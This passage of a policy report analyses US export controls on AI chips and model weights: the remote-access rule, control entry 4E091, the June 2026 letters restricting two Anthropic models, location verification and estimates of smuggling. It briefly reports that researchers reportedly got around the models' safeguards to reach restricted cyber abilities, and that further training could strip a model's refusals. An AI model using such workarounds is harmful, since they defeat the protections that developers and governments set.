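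The rule is also inconsistent about how long the exemption lasts. Katten point out that the introduction lets operators serving recommender systems continue for 90 days before they need a licence, whereas the regulatory text exempts them without a time limit. The regulatory text normally prevails, but an operator with a large Chinese customer would be wise to ask BIS before February.

### What 12 million TPP can do

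An H100 has a TPP of about 15,832, so the limit is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips.

The National Law Review lists equivalents of 758 H100s for newer hardware, including 334 of Nvidia's B200s, 223 of its B300s, or five racks of 72 B200s each. The B300's TPP comes from its speed with 4-bit numbers, which developers use more for running models than for training them. As a result, 223 B300s do about a third less 16-bit work than 758 H100s, even though their TPP is the same.

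TPP includes the bit length, so dividing the limit by 16 gives the speed with 16-bit numbers, which is 750,000 trillion operations a second, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷. If the chips sustain 40 percent of that, they perform 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, and a training run of 10²⁵ operations takes

10²⁵ ÷ (3 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 3.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or 386 days.

| Training run | With 16-bit numbers | With 8-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
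| 10²⁵ operations (EU threshold) | 386 days | 193 days |
| 10²⁶ operations (American threshold) | 10.6 years | 5.3 years |

The second column is optimistic because it assumes that the chips also sustain 40 percent of their higher 8-bit speed. DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for much of V3's training, but its H800s averaged only about a third of their peak 16-bit speed.

The limit is therefore far below what a developer needs for a frontier run. Completing 10²⁶ operations in 180 days takes 16,300 H100s, more than 20 times as many as the limit allows. A Chinese company can't get close to that number at a single data centre without somebody needing a licence.

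Computing power just below the limit can still train a good model. DeepSeek's two-month training run for V3, the model behind R1, would have taken five to six months on 757 chips of the same speed, which falls just under the limit. A laboratory willing to wait that long could rent enough computing power to train such a model without triggering the new control.

A company could also rent 700 H100s from each of 20 unconnected data centres, which would give it 14,000 chips without any site exceeding the limit. It would have to connect the sites to use all the chips in a single training run, which would be slow over long distances and might turn the sites into "linked data centers". It wouldn't need to connect them to answer customers' questions.

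The rule covers running a model as well as training one, because it limits computing capacity regardless of use. This was deliberate, since the Bureau of Industry and Security cites both activities in its reasons for the rule. Even at 10 percent of their peak speed, 758 H100s running a model with 100 billion weights can generate about 375 answers of 1,000 tokens every second, or 32 million a day. A Chinese company with a popular chatbot in Indonesia could exceed the limit without training anything.

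The limit also doesn't appear to depend on how long the customer has the chips. A company that rents 750 H100s for five years stays under it, even though it can do about 240 times as much computing as a company that exceeds it by renting 800 for a week. A limit on total chip-hours would correspond better to training compute, but chip sellers would find it harder to apply because they would have to know the length of every rental in advance.

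### The older allowance

The AI Diffusion Rule let each company buy a small quantity of chips without a licence, up to 26.9 million TPP a year, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). This is about 1,700 H100s. WilmerHale call the new limit "notably low" by comparison and expect more companies to exceed it.

The comparison makes the new limit look stricter than it is. The old allowance was for buyers outside the embargoed countries and renewed every year, so a university in Poland could have accumulated 5,100 H100s in three years. The new limit is for Chinese companies and others that generally can't buy any H100s without a licence, so being able to rent 757 is an exception to a near-ban. The new rule mainly burdens data centres and their suppliers, who must now keep count.

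Chinese companies don't always get even the 757 chips, because BIS applies a second test. The 2023 licence requirement in section 744.23 covers chips that are "for an entity" that is Chinese-owned and located abroad. BIS now says this includes chips in a data centre where such a company is the only remote user or uses more than half of the total computing power.

The table shows how the two tests work together when a data centre's only restricted customer is Chinese. A "yes" in either of the last two columns means the supplier needs a licence if it knows the facts.

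| H100s in the data centre | H100s rented by the Chinese company | More than 12 million TPP? | More than half of the computing power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | Yes (15.8 million) | No (10%) |
| 3,000 | 2,000 | Yes (31.7 million) | Yes (67%) |
| 2,000 | 500 | No (7.9 million) | No (25%) |
| 400 | 300 | No (4.7 million) | Yes (75%) |

The second test stops a Chinese company from having a small data centre built for its own use under someone else's name. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole* reports that in November 2026 Nvidia told data-centre operators that at least 51 percent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies. Nvidia seems to have had a similar aim.

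### Whether BIS had the authority

Before November 2026, BIS itself seemed to think it needed a new law to control renting. It supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill sponsored by Representative Michael Lawler of New York. *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (Wise, 2026) explains that the bill would amend ECRA to let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items, as well as their export, reexport and transfer. BIS could then issue licences for access and punish violations. Lawler told Congress that the existing "physical export controls" did not apply to remote access.

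The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. Senators from both parties introduced a companion bill, but the legislation had not become law as of 18 November. If the Senate doesn't pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next one.

BIS then issued the remote-access rule without the bill. In its press release, BIS described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this wording as a sign that the government was divided over the rule.

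The government's best argument is that the rule regulates exports of chips, which ECRA lets BIS control, rather than a service. BIS has long made such controls depend on how the buyer will use the item. On this view, refusing to ship chips to a data centre because of its Chinese tenants is no different in principle from refusing to ship them to a weapons laboratory. BIS can also say that an agency may support a clearer law without conceding that the existing one is insufficient. The bill would in any case do more than the rule, because it would let BIS regulate access itself. BIS could then presumably stop a Chinese company from renting chips in Texas, which the rule doesn't restrict.

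That argument is strong for new shipments. It is weaker for chips that a data centre already has, because nothing moves when the operator signs a new tenant, so BIS has to rely on the legal definition of an in-country transfer, which includes a change of use. The argument is weakest where a Chinese tenant was there before the rule and stays, because neither the chips' location nor their use has changed. That may be why BIS threatens those operators with future restrictions instead of naming an existing prohibition they would breach.

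### Whether renting was ever lawful

Another dispute is over what section 744.23 required in the past. BIS claims that the section "is not, and has never been" limited to chips delivered to restricted companies, and that since 2023 it has covered data centres with a dominant Chinese user. It advises companies that have breached this requirement to report themselves. An operator in Malaysia that relied on the advisory opinions to build a data centre for a Chinese tenant in 2024 may now learn that its supplier needed a licence.

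Morrison Foerster call the claims by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) about past arrangements "contestable", and the bureau's record supports that view. In October 2023, in the rules that introduced the "for an entity" wording, BIS wrote that it was concerned about China renting computing power and that it "continues to evaluate how it may approach this through a regulatory response". If BIS had just prohibited some of that renting, it would probably have said so. On 31 May 2026, BIS also issued guidance on the licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad. It assured genuine data-centre operators that, "until further notice", the guidance did not require them to stop using their chips if they otherwise followed the regulations.

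BIS can reply that the words "for an entity" are broad enough to include a company that has a data centre built for its sole use, even if another company is named on the invoice. That is a fair reading, but it is harder to justify punishing people who relied on the bureau's earlier and more specific statements.

### Objections from industry and the government's reply

Much of the published criticism so far comes from law firms that advise chipmakers, cloud companies and data centres. Holland & Knight expects a significant new burden at every level of the supply chain, because a seller must now learn about its customer's customers, and sometimes about the companies that those customers supply with models. A data centre may have confidentiality agreements with its tenants, and a reseller may not want to reveal its clients to a chip supplier that also sells to its competitors.

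The burden also falls on lenders. Katten advises banks that lend to data centres to check the tenants for Chinese ownership and to write export-control conditions into their loans, because a data centre may be unable to repay if its largest tenant turns out to need a licence and BIS refuses it. The firm also recommends that operators reserve the right to audit and cut off customers, and that they track how much computing power each group of affiliated customers receives across all linked sites.

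American cloud companies complain that the remote-access control has no exception for them like the one for chip shipments to Malaysia. An American company needs a licence to rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company from its data centre in Johor, Malaysia, but can rent out 10,000 from a data centre in Virginia without one. The 2024 customer-identification proposal would have at least imposed reporting duties for the Virginia data centre. The legal reason for the difference is that the Virginia chips have not been exported, but it's hard to see a security reason for it.

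The government answers the general complaint by arguing that renting chips gives a Chinese company much the same thing as buying them. BIS calls the control "a logical extension" of the licence requirement for chips sold to Chinese-owned companies abroad. This is persuasive as policy, because a ban on buying chips achieves little if the buyer can rent the same ones. Critics can accept that and still object that BIS should have defined its terms, consulted first and dropped its claims about the past.

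BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, about a month before the deadline for existing data centres. Morrison Foerster say companies should comment in particular on the 12-million limit and the way BIS adds up computing power. BIS can revise an interim final rule in response to comments, but it doesn't have to do so before the data-centre deadline.

Apparently nobody had challenged the rule in court by the start of December. ECRA excludes ordinary judicial review, which makes a lawsuit difficult, but a company could still argue that BIS had exceeded the powers Congress gave it. The best test case would probably come from a data-centre operator that BIS tried to penalise for renting to a Chinese customer before November 2026. Its lawyers could cite the advisory opinions, the October 2023 statement and BIS's support for the Remote Access Security Act.

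## Restricting trained models and access to them

A laboratory in China that cannot buy or rent enough chips to train a frontier model could still get one if somebody sent it the weights. A model with a trillion active weights of one byte each takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training the model on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, or about 180 days on 19,600 H100s, but a single server with eight H200s has enough memory to run it.

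The recipient can also develop the model further. Extra training that uses 1 percent of the original run's compute takes 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, which 750 H100s could complete in about 46 days. That might be enough to make the model better at a military task or to remove its refusals. A government that restricts chips to slow foreign development therefore has good reason to restrict finished weights too.

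The US government has tried to restrict trained models twice. In January 2025 BIS imposed a control on a class of closed weights but never enforced it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted access to two named models, then lifted the restriction 18 days later.

### Control number 4E091

The first control, entry 4E091, required a licence to export the weights of any closed model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. In the preamble to the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS explained that a model's design and supporting code are often public or fairly easy to reconstruct, but produce nothing useful without the weights. It added that someone who has the weights can more easily remove the developer's safeguards.

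BIS called training compute "a reasonable proxy" for performance and promised to consider better measures. It chose 10²⁶ because weaker models were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered similar ones, so a lower line would have achieved little. Government experts also expected the generation of models above the line to make developing weapons and carrying out cyberattacks significantly easier. According to Transformer's *New AI export controls have leaked. Here's what you need to know* (2025), which describes a December 2024 draft, no known model had yet crossed the line. Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI identified as crossing it, came out the month after BIS published the rule.

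For most destinations, applicants faced a presumption of denial. BIS reasoned that a single leak could give a terrorist group permanent use of a model, because nobody could recall the copies. The terms were much easier for companies headquartered in the United States or one of 18 allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan. These companies could keep controlled weights anywhere outside the D:5 countries and Macau without a licence, provided the site was secure enough.

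Under the security terms in AGORA's copy of the rule, the company had to keep the weights on machines that held no other organisation's data, vet the staff, and cap the rate at which information could leave through each interface. If the permitted rate would let someone copy out the weights within six months, the interface had to be narrow and built for a purpose such as answering prompts. Copying out the one-terabyte model in six months would take about 64 kilobytes a second, or roughly 16 answers of 1,000 tokens every second, which any popular chatbot would exceed.

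Transformer concluded that BIS mostly wanted companies to store their weights securely. That seems right, since American developers had little desire to send closed weights to China but wanted to run their models in data centres abroad.

The control also covered models that foreigners trained on US-regulated chips. But BIS imposed no new restriction on using a model over the internet, and it exempted the foreign employees of American and allied companies from the deemed-export requirement. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic covered both internet use and foreign employees.

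### Open weights and the moving line

BIS exempted published weights, including those of any future open model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It judged that the benefits to small companies, safety researchers and others outweighed the risks "for now", partly because the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones.

BIS also exempted closed models less capable than the strongest open model, because a foreign army has no reason to steal a closed model when a stronger open one is available to everyone. If the best open model performed as well as closed models trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a developer could freely export the weights of any closed model trained with fewer. Exporters could work out for themselves whether a model was exempt, or ask BIS.

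The wording of this exemption did not quite match its purpose. The preamble compares how powerful the closed model and the best open model are, but the note to the control entry exempts a closed model if it was trained with fewer operations than someone would need to train a model as capable as the best open one. Suppose a developer with very efficient methods publishes a model that took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train and outperforms a closed model that took 1.5 × 10²⁶. Read literally, the note leaves the closed model under control, although anybody can download a better one. BIS could have avoided this by assuming ordinary training methods, but the note does not specify which methods to assume.

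The rule also exempted some closed models built on open ones. A company could train an open model further and keep the result outside the control if the extra training used no more than 2 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 percent of the compute figure for matching the best open model, whichever was higher.

Suppose that figure is 9 × 10²⁵ and the company starts from an open model that took the same amount. The 25 percent limit is then 2.25 × 10²⁵, the higher of the two. If the company adds 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, the total passes 10²⁶ but the new weights remain exempt. If it adds 3 × 10²⁵, it needs a licence to export them. The allowance exempted ordinary fine-tuning, but a company that used a published model as the first stage of a much larger run still needed a licence to export the resulting weights.

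A foreign company that fine-tuned a controlled closed model, or compressed its weights to a lower precision, still had a controlled model.

*The open weight paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the exemptions made the control "largely symbolic", since models such as Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen qualified automatically. This is a strong objection if the aim was to keep capable AI from China altogether. BIS had the narrower aim of protecting closed models' lead over open ones, and the exemptions fit that aim fairly well.

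### Twenty-two months in the regulations

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, and BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told enforcement officials not to apply it, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. The department said the requirements "would have stifled American innovation", Star Tribune's *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* reports. It objected to the rule as a whole, most of which concerned chips. The control on model weights also went unenforced, though the department had published no separate argument against it.

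Entry 4E091 stayed in the regulations, so a later administration could in principle have enforced it. The law firm Pillsbury describes companies as having to make "risk-based decisions" about whether to comply. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the head of GAO, Congress's audit office, whether the announcement counted as a rule. If it did, the department would have had to submit it to Congress.

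BIS sent a replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule to the White House for review in February 2026 but withdrew it two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In November, BIS removed the AI Diffusion Rule in the same document as the control on rented chips. BIS noted in that document that the rule "has never been enforced", The Vanguard USA reports. BIS therefore has no record of how exporters would have classified their models or whether the security terms would have worked.

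### The ENFORCE Act

Congress had considered a firmer legal basis for controlling models. In May 2024 Representative Michael McCaul and members of both parties introduced the ENFORCE Act, which would have amended ECRA to let BIS control exports of "covered artificial intelligence systems". The bill would have defined these systems by their dangerous capabilities, much as Executive Order 14110 did, until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition.

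The bill would also have let the department stop Americans from helping foreigners develop such systems. ECRA allows restrictions on this kind of help only for weapons and a few other subjects. The bill would have removed an obstacle to controlling open weights as well, namely the protection for "informational materials" that ECRA takes from the emergency powers act.

Supporters of the bill wanted to settle the department's authority before a dangerous model appeared. Open-source developers feared that officials would use that authority to stop them from publishing. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by a large majority, but the full House never voted on it, and it lapsed in January 2025. When the department decided to restrict two models in 2026, it had to rely on the older law.

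### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 letters

On 2 June 2026 the White House released an executive order that set up a voluntary way for AI developers to work with the government on releasing frontier models. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later. Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S* calculates that the public had access to Fable 5 for a little over three days.

The Commerce Department's letter of 12 June, signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick, required a licence before Anthropic exported or transferred either model or gave any foreign person access to it. Anthropic shut down both models for everyone, including Americans. According to The Next Web (2026), it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. Knowing a user's location would not have been enough, because the letter also covered foreign persons in the United States, such as a French engineer working in Texas on a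 visa. Checking passports would not have been enough either, because a French citizen with permanent residence in the United States is not a foreign person under export law.

Accounts of the danger differ. According to press reports summarised by Mayer Brown, an American company told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards, giving users access to cyber abilities that Anthropic had meant to restrict, including finding unknown software flaws and writing working attacks. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other developers' models shared them, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

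The government gave no public reason when it issued the order. This allowed speculation that officials were singling out Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply-chain risk in February. Anthropic had an interest in calling the problem minor, and outsiders had no official evidence with which to check its account.

The second letter, on 26 June, exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The requirement still applied to Fable 5. Anthropic announced that it could provide Mythos 5 to American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. This made some sense if the worry was cyberattacks, because defenders could use the model to find flaws in their own systems before attackers did. Also on 26 June, another AI developer limited the release of its new models to a small group of partners at the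 government's request. The government got a similar result there without a licence requirement.

The department ended the controls on both models on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*, 2026).

### Whether an answer is an export

The letter of 12 June cited section 4817 of ECRA, the provision on emerging technologies, as a legal ground. It also cited section 744.22 of the EAR, under which BIS can tell a company that it needs a licence because an item may go to foreign military intelligence.

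**Section 4817.** Mayer Brown objects that the legal definition of technology requires an item that the technology is necessary to develop, produce or use, and that the department never identified one for Anthropic's models. The definition in the EAR includes the word "models", but that wording dates from 1996 at the latest, long before models of this kind. If the department was treating the model itself as the controlled technology, instead of its weights or source code, it was doing so for the first time.

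Section 744.22 concerns military-intelligence users and uses tied to particular countries, such as China, Russia and Venezuela. The letter's licence requirement covered every foreign person, including people with no link to those countries or to military intelligence. The Harvard Law Review essay also notes that the department did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve. Mayer Brown accept that the models' reported abilities gave BIS some factual basis for fearing foreign military use, but they know of no precedent for responding with a worldwide requirement.

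Both grounds also apply only if access counts as an export or a release. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer but never sees the weights, design or code. By the same test, Anthropic's foreign staff who work directly with the weights probably do receive technology, so the letter had a firmer basis for them than for customers.

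The government could argue that access to a model reveals it indirectly, because a customer can use its answers for distillation. The Harvard essay answers this argument by comparing chatbots to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from object code, yet the regulations don't treat giving a foreigner object code as a deemed export. It is hard to see why access to a chatbot should be treated differently.

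Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested another argument, that some individual answers might be controlled technology. The regulations already cover certain technology for developing intrusion software, and a model could include that technology in an answer to a foreign user. This argument is more plausible than treating every answer as a release of the model. But it would justify controlling only particular kinds of output, and the department had restricted the two models entirely.

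A court might have settled some of these questions in *Legion LegalTech v. United States*, which Legion LegalTech, an American maker of litigation software, filed on 23 June. The company had built Fable 5 into its product and employed developers in Canada. It argued that no existing export classification covers access to a model hosted in the cloud, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, and that the directive exceeded the authority granted by ECRA and other statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). It also claimed that the model and its answers were protected informational materials.

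Legion dropped its suit after the department withdrew the order (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). No judge ruled on whether access to a model is an export, so the department could make the same argument again.

### Naming a model or defining a class

Naming the models has advantages in an emergency. The department didn't have to estimate training compute or agree on a measure of cyber ability, and it could act within days on information it preferred to keep secret.

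But naming a model doesn't identify what makes it dangerous. If Anthropic was right that other models had the same weakness, a foreign attacker could switch to one of them. A competitor about to release a similar model couldn't tell whether it would receive a letter too. It is also unclear how much Anthropic would have had to change Fable 5 before it counted as a different model. The April 2025 letter to Nvidia was better drafted in this respect, since it covered the H20 and any chip with similar memory or link speed.

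Mayer Brown suggests a way to turn such a letter into a general rule. BIS has a temporary category, 0Y521, for items that it wants to control but has not yet placed on the permanent list. BIS could use it to publish the technical features that concern it, and every developer could compare its models with them. BIS did this in January 2020 for software that trains neural networks to find objects in satellite images. That entry listed what the software had to do without naming a product. A similar entry for cyber abilities would still need a test, with all the problems of measuring what a model can do.

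The government has since moved towards defining a class of models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the voluntary review framework of August 2026 covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art", and the White House has not published it. A vague definition does less harm in a voluntary scheme than in a licence requirement, where a company breaks the law if it wrongly assumes its model isn't covered.

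A class-wide control on access could test for ownership, which is more practical than testing for nationality. Since September 2025 Anthropic has refused service to companies that are majority-owned from China or certain other countries, wherever they operate. Ownership is hard to verify too, but a developer can ask a business customer about it once, when the customer opens an account.

### What open weights and distillation leave to control

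Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. Its estimate in late 2024, shortly before BIS published 4E091, was about a year. If BIS restored the control with its link to open models, a typical closed model might need a licence for only about four months before an open model caught up. Restricting American companies would not stop open models from catching up, because Chinese developers publish many of the strongest ones.

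Distillation also gets around a control on model weights, because the foreign laboratory needs only the model's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If each exchange averaged 1,000 tokens, the total would be about 16 billion tokens, or about a thousandth of the text DeepSeek used to pre-train V3.

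That is far too little to replace pre-training, but post-training needs much less data if the examples are good. In January 2025 DeepSeek fine-tuned several smaller open models on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, which made them much better at mathematics and programming. A laboratory that distils a model still needs a capable model of its own to start from, and chips to train it. Chip controls therefore slow distillation somewhat, but controls on weights don't affect it.

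There is still a reasonable case for controlling closed weights. Four months can matter a lot for a model that finds software flaws, because defenders can use that time to repair them. The figure is also an average, so open models may take longer to match a closed one at a particular dangerous skill. Distilled copies also usually fall short of the original model, especially on skills that the developer's safeguards keep out of the original's answers.

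Having a model's weights also gives a customer more control than having access to the model. A developer that provides access through its own service can monitor use, close an account, or fix a weak safeguard for everyone at once. It can't do any of this for a copy of the weights that someone else holds. Laws against stealing trade secrets offer some protection, but they don't apply when a company sends its own weights to a careless partner abroad. A licence requirement with security terms would cover that transfer.

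The control would probably cost little, because developers of closed models already guard their weights for commercial reasons. It would mainly burden companies that want to serve foreign customers from local data centres. Before BIS published the rule, Transformer wrote that the security requirements would be expensive but might be worth the cost if weights became valuable enough to steal. Tying the control to open models would limit that cost, because a developer would no longer need a licence once everyone could download a better model.

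## Detecting breaches and measuring the effect on frontier development

Officials who enforce AI export controls rarely see a breach happen, so they have to infer it from invoices, company registers, electricity use and network signals. Most of this evidence is about where chips are. A little of it can indicate that somebody is training a large model, and almost none of it is about what the model is for.

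### What an enforcer can observe

**Sales records** show that chips exist and who first received them. An official can use the number of chips to calculate the largest training run they allow, but can't tell from it whether anyone has started one. The records also stop at the last honest seller, because a buyer who passes chips on illegally won't report it.

**Ownership records** help officials notice that several small buyers belong to one group, or that a Singapore company has a parent in Hangzhou, but they contain nothing about model training.

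**Power use** is harder to hide, since a site with 16,300 H100s needs a grid connection and cooling equipment for about 11 megawatts. Total power use doesn't distinguish training from other work, but rapid swings in demand are one clue to training. They occur because thousands of chips calculate and then wait for each other in step. Meta reported swings of tens of megawatts when it trained Llama 3. The power needed to serve a chatbot's users rises and falls more gradually over the day. But only the operator or the electricity company can measure the rapid swings, and operators have ordinary reasons to smooth them out.

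**Cloud records** are the best evidence of a training run. A provider knows how many chips a customer rents, for how long, and whether the chips exchange a lot of data. A customer who keeps thousands of closely connected chips busy for two months is probably training something, but the provider would have to examine the customer's code or data to learn what. Tang and Tran report that their working group was wary of such monitoring because most of those monitored would be researchers and companies doing nothing wrong.

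| Evidence | Do the chips exist? | Is a large training run under way? | What is the run for? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales records | Yes, up to the last recorded sale | No | No |
| Ownership records | No | No | At most a hint, if the owner supplies an army |
| Power use | Probably, at large sites | Sometimes | No |
| Location signals | Yes, and roughly where | No | No |
| Cloud billing and network records | Yes | Often | No |
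| Inspection of a customer's code and data | Yes | Yes | Partly |

Even the last row has only "partly" for purpose, because commercial work and AGI work can look the same.

### Location verification

A chip can help officials locate it by answering a message from a server whose position they know. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the message has to go both ways, so

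maximum distance in kilometres = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds.

Suppose a seller has a licence to send a chip to Johor, in Malaysia, and a server in Singapore times the chip's reply to a message. If the reply arrives within 3 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away and can't be in China. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. A slow network can make a chip seem farther away but never closer, so congestion causes false alarms but doesn't hide a smuggled chip. The method requires each chip to sign its reply with a secret key, since otherwise another machine near the server could answer for it.

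Tang and Tran's working group put the accuracy of early versions of location verification at a few hundred miles. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology of about 20 miles at best. Either is accurate enough to tell Johor from Shenzhen. But Hanoi is less than 100 miles from the Chinese border, so a method accurate only to a few hundred miles couldn't show whether a chip licensed for Hanoi had been taken into China.

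*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" outside the United States, meaning newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, must use its free Fleet Intelligence software. Nvidia gave no date for the requirement. The software estimates a chip's location from server data and signal delays and covers more than 100,000 chips, according to *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026). If 100,000 chips were all B200s, each about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, they would make up little more than 1 percent of the world's AI computing power. In February the location feature also seemed to work only on Blackwell chips, which would leave out the older H100s that smugglers mostly handled in 2024.

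A smuggler can also keep a chip from contacting the server. Officials then know only that the chip has stopped responding, which also happens when a chip breaks or sits in a warehouse. Tang and Tran's group therefore valued location signals mainly for deciding which chips to investigate.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring something like this. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42–0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the last senator whose consent was needed agreed to include the act in the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

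In June, Representative Bill Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) set out a version of the text, which may have changed since. It gave the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced data-centre chips that go abroad. The mechanism could be a signal to a server, an inspection of the site, or a regular statement from a trusted company that all its chips are accounted for. The department didn't have to require a remote "kill switch" or any physical change to the chips, and the amendment didn't apply to chips inside the United States.

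The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, later said Nvidia representatives had told him privately, though never in writing, that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia's November announcement largely establishes that rough location checks are feasible on recent chips.

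It is less clear whether the checks would catch determined smugglers. In the post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a critic who disclaims legal expertise, objects that the committee's version calls for "periodic" inspections when they should be random, so that nobody can prepare for them. This objection is sound. In March 2026 the US government arrested a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer and two colleagues on suspicion of diverting Nvidia servers to China, and BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* reports that they allegedly deceived auditors. Rehman also complains that the bill's first version, from May 2025, allowed 180 days instead of a year, and that the department is allowed but not required to keep a record of every exported chip's location and user.

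### Training spread over several sites

An enforcer who looks for large sites may miss a run that uses several small ones. Ten sites with 1,630 H100s each would draw about 1.1 megawatts apiece, much like an ordinary commercial computing hall. Tang and Tran's group reasoned that if a developer divided a run among about ten clusters, officials would have to set their monitoring threshold ten times lower to notice it. Officials would then have to examine many more harmless customers and compare payments, identities and timing across accounts.

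Dividing a training run among sites is difficult because the chips must keep sharing results. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method in which each site trains its own copy of the model for a while before the copies are merged. In their tests on small models, it needed about 500 times less communication than ordinary training, with little loss of quality. One of the best-documented runs across continents, Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 of 2024, trained a model with 10 billion weights on 1 trillion tokens. That took about 6 × 10²² operations, less than a thousandth of the American threshold of 10²⁶.

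The largest companies already train across linked data centres, but they do it openly, over high-capacity cables they own or lease. A hidden run near the frontier would need thousands of chips at every site and a staff to keep them working together. Each site also adds suppliers, landlords and employees who might reveal the run. For now, spreading a run over several sites weakens a rule based on the size of one cluster much more than it weakens an investigation of the developer.

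### How many chips reach China illegally

The most detailed estimate of smuggling, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), puts the computing power smuggled to China by the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, measured in 8-bit operations per second.

Epoch AI combined two methods. One starts from chips leaving legitimate channels. Indictments and press investigations allege that about 282,000 H100-equivalents were diverted by smugglers or can't be accounted for by companies. Epoch AI reduced this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. It assumed that between 10 and 80 percent of smuggling comes to light, most likely about a quarter. This method gave a median estimate of 530,000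 H100-equivalents.

The other method starts from the market inside China, where selling these chips is legal. It multiplies the number of vendors, probably between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each sells in a year, which could be anywhere from about 200 to 12,000. Including chips that bypass the vendors, the median estimate was 700,000 chips.

The detection rate is close to a guess, since Epoch AI based it partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. About nine tenths of the alleged total comes from two cases that no court has decided, including the Super Micro case. But investigators are unlikely to have found everything.

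Earlier estimates are similar. CNAS (2025), a paper from the US policy institute Center for a New American Security, gave a median of 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both built on the CNAS model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent.

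If the median estimate is right, China's smuggled chips could together complete about 40 training runs of 10²⁶ operations each in 180 days. In practice, the chips are scattered among many buyers, and Nvidia won't repair them.

### Who does the enforcing

The amounts are much smaller in a case that has reached a guilty plea. In October 2025, Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling. Prosecutors described exports and attempted exports of at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s over about eight months, with false paperwork about the goods and their destination. According to Epoch AI, the plea deal indicates that 1,776 H100s are believed to have reached China, which is about 0.25 percent of Epoch's median estimate for all smuggling.

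The public record contains less about Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of diverting chips. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department added it and six other Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List on 23 November 2026. A listing is an administrative decision, and no court has found that Megaspeed smuggled anything.

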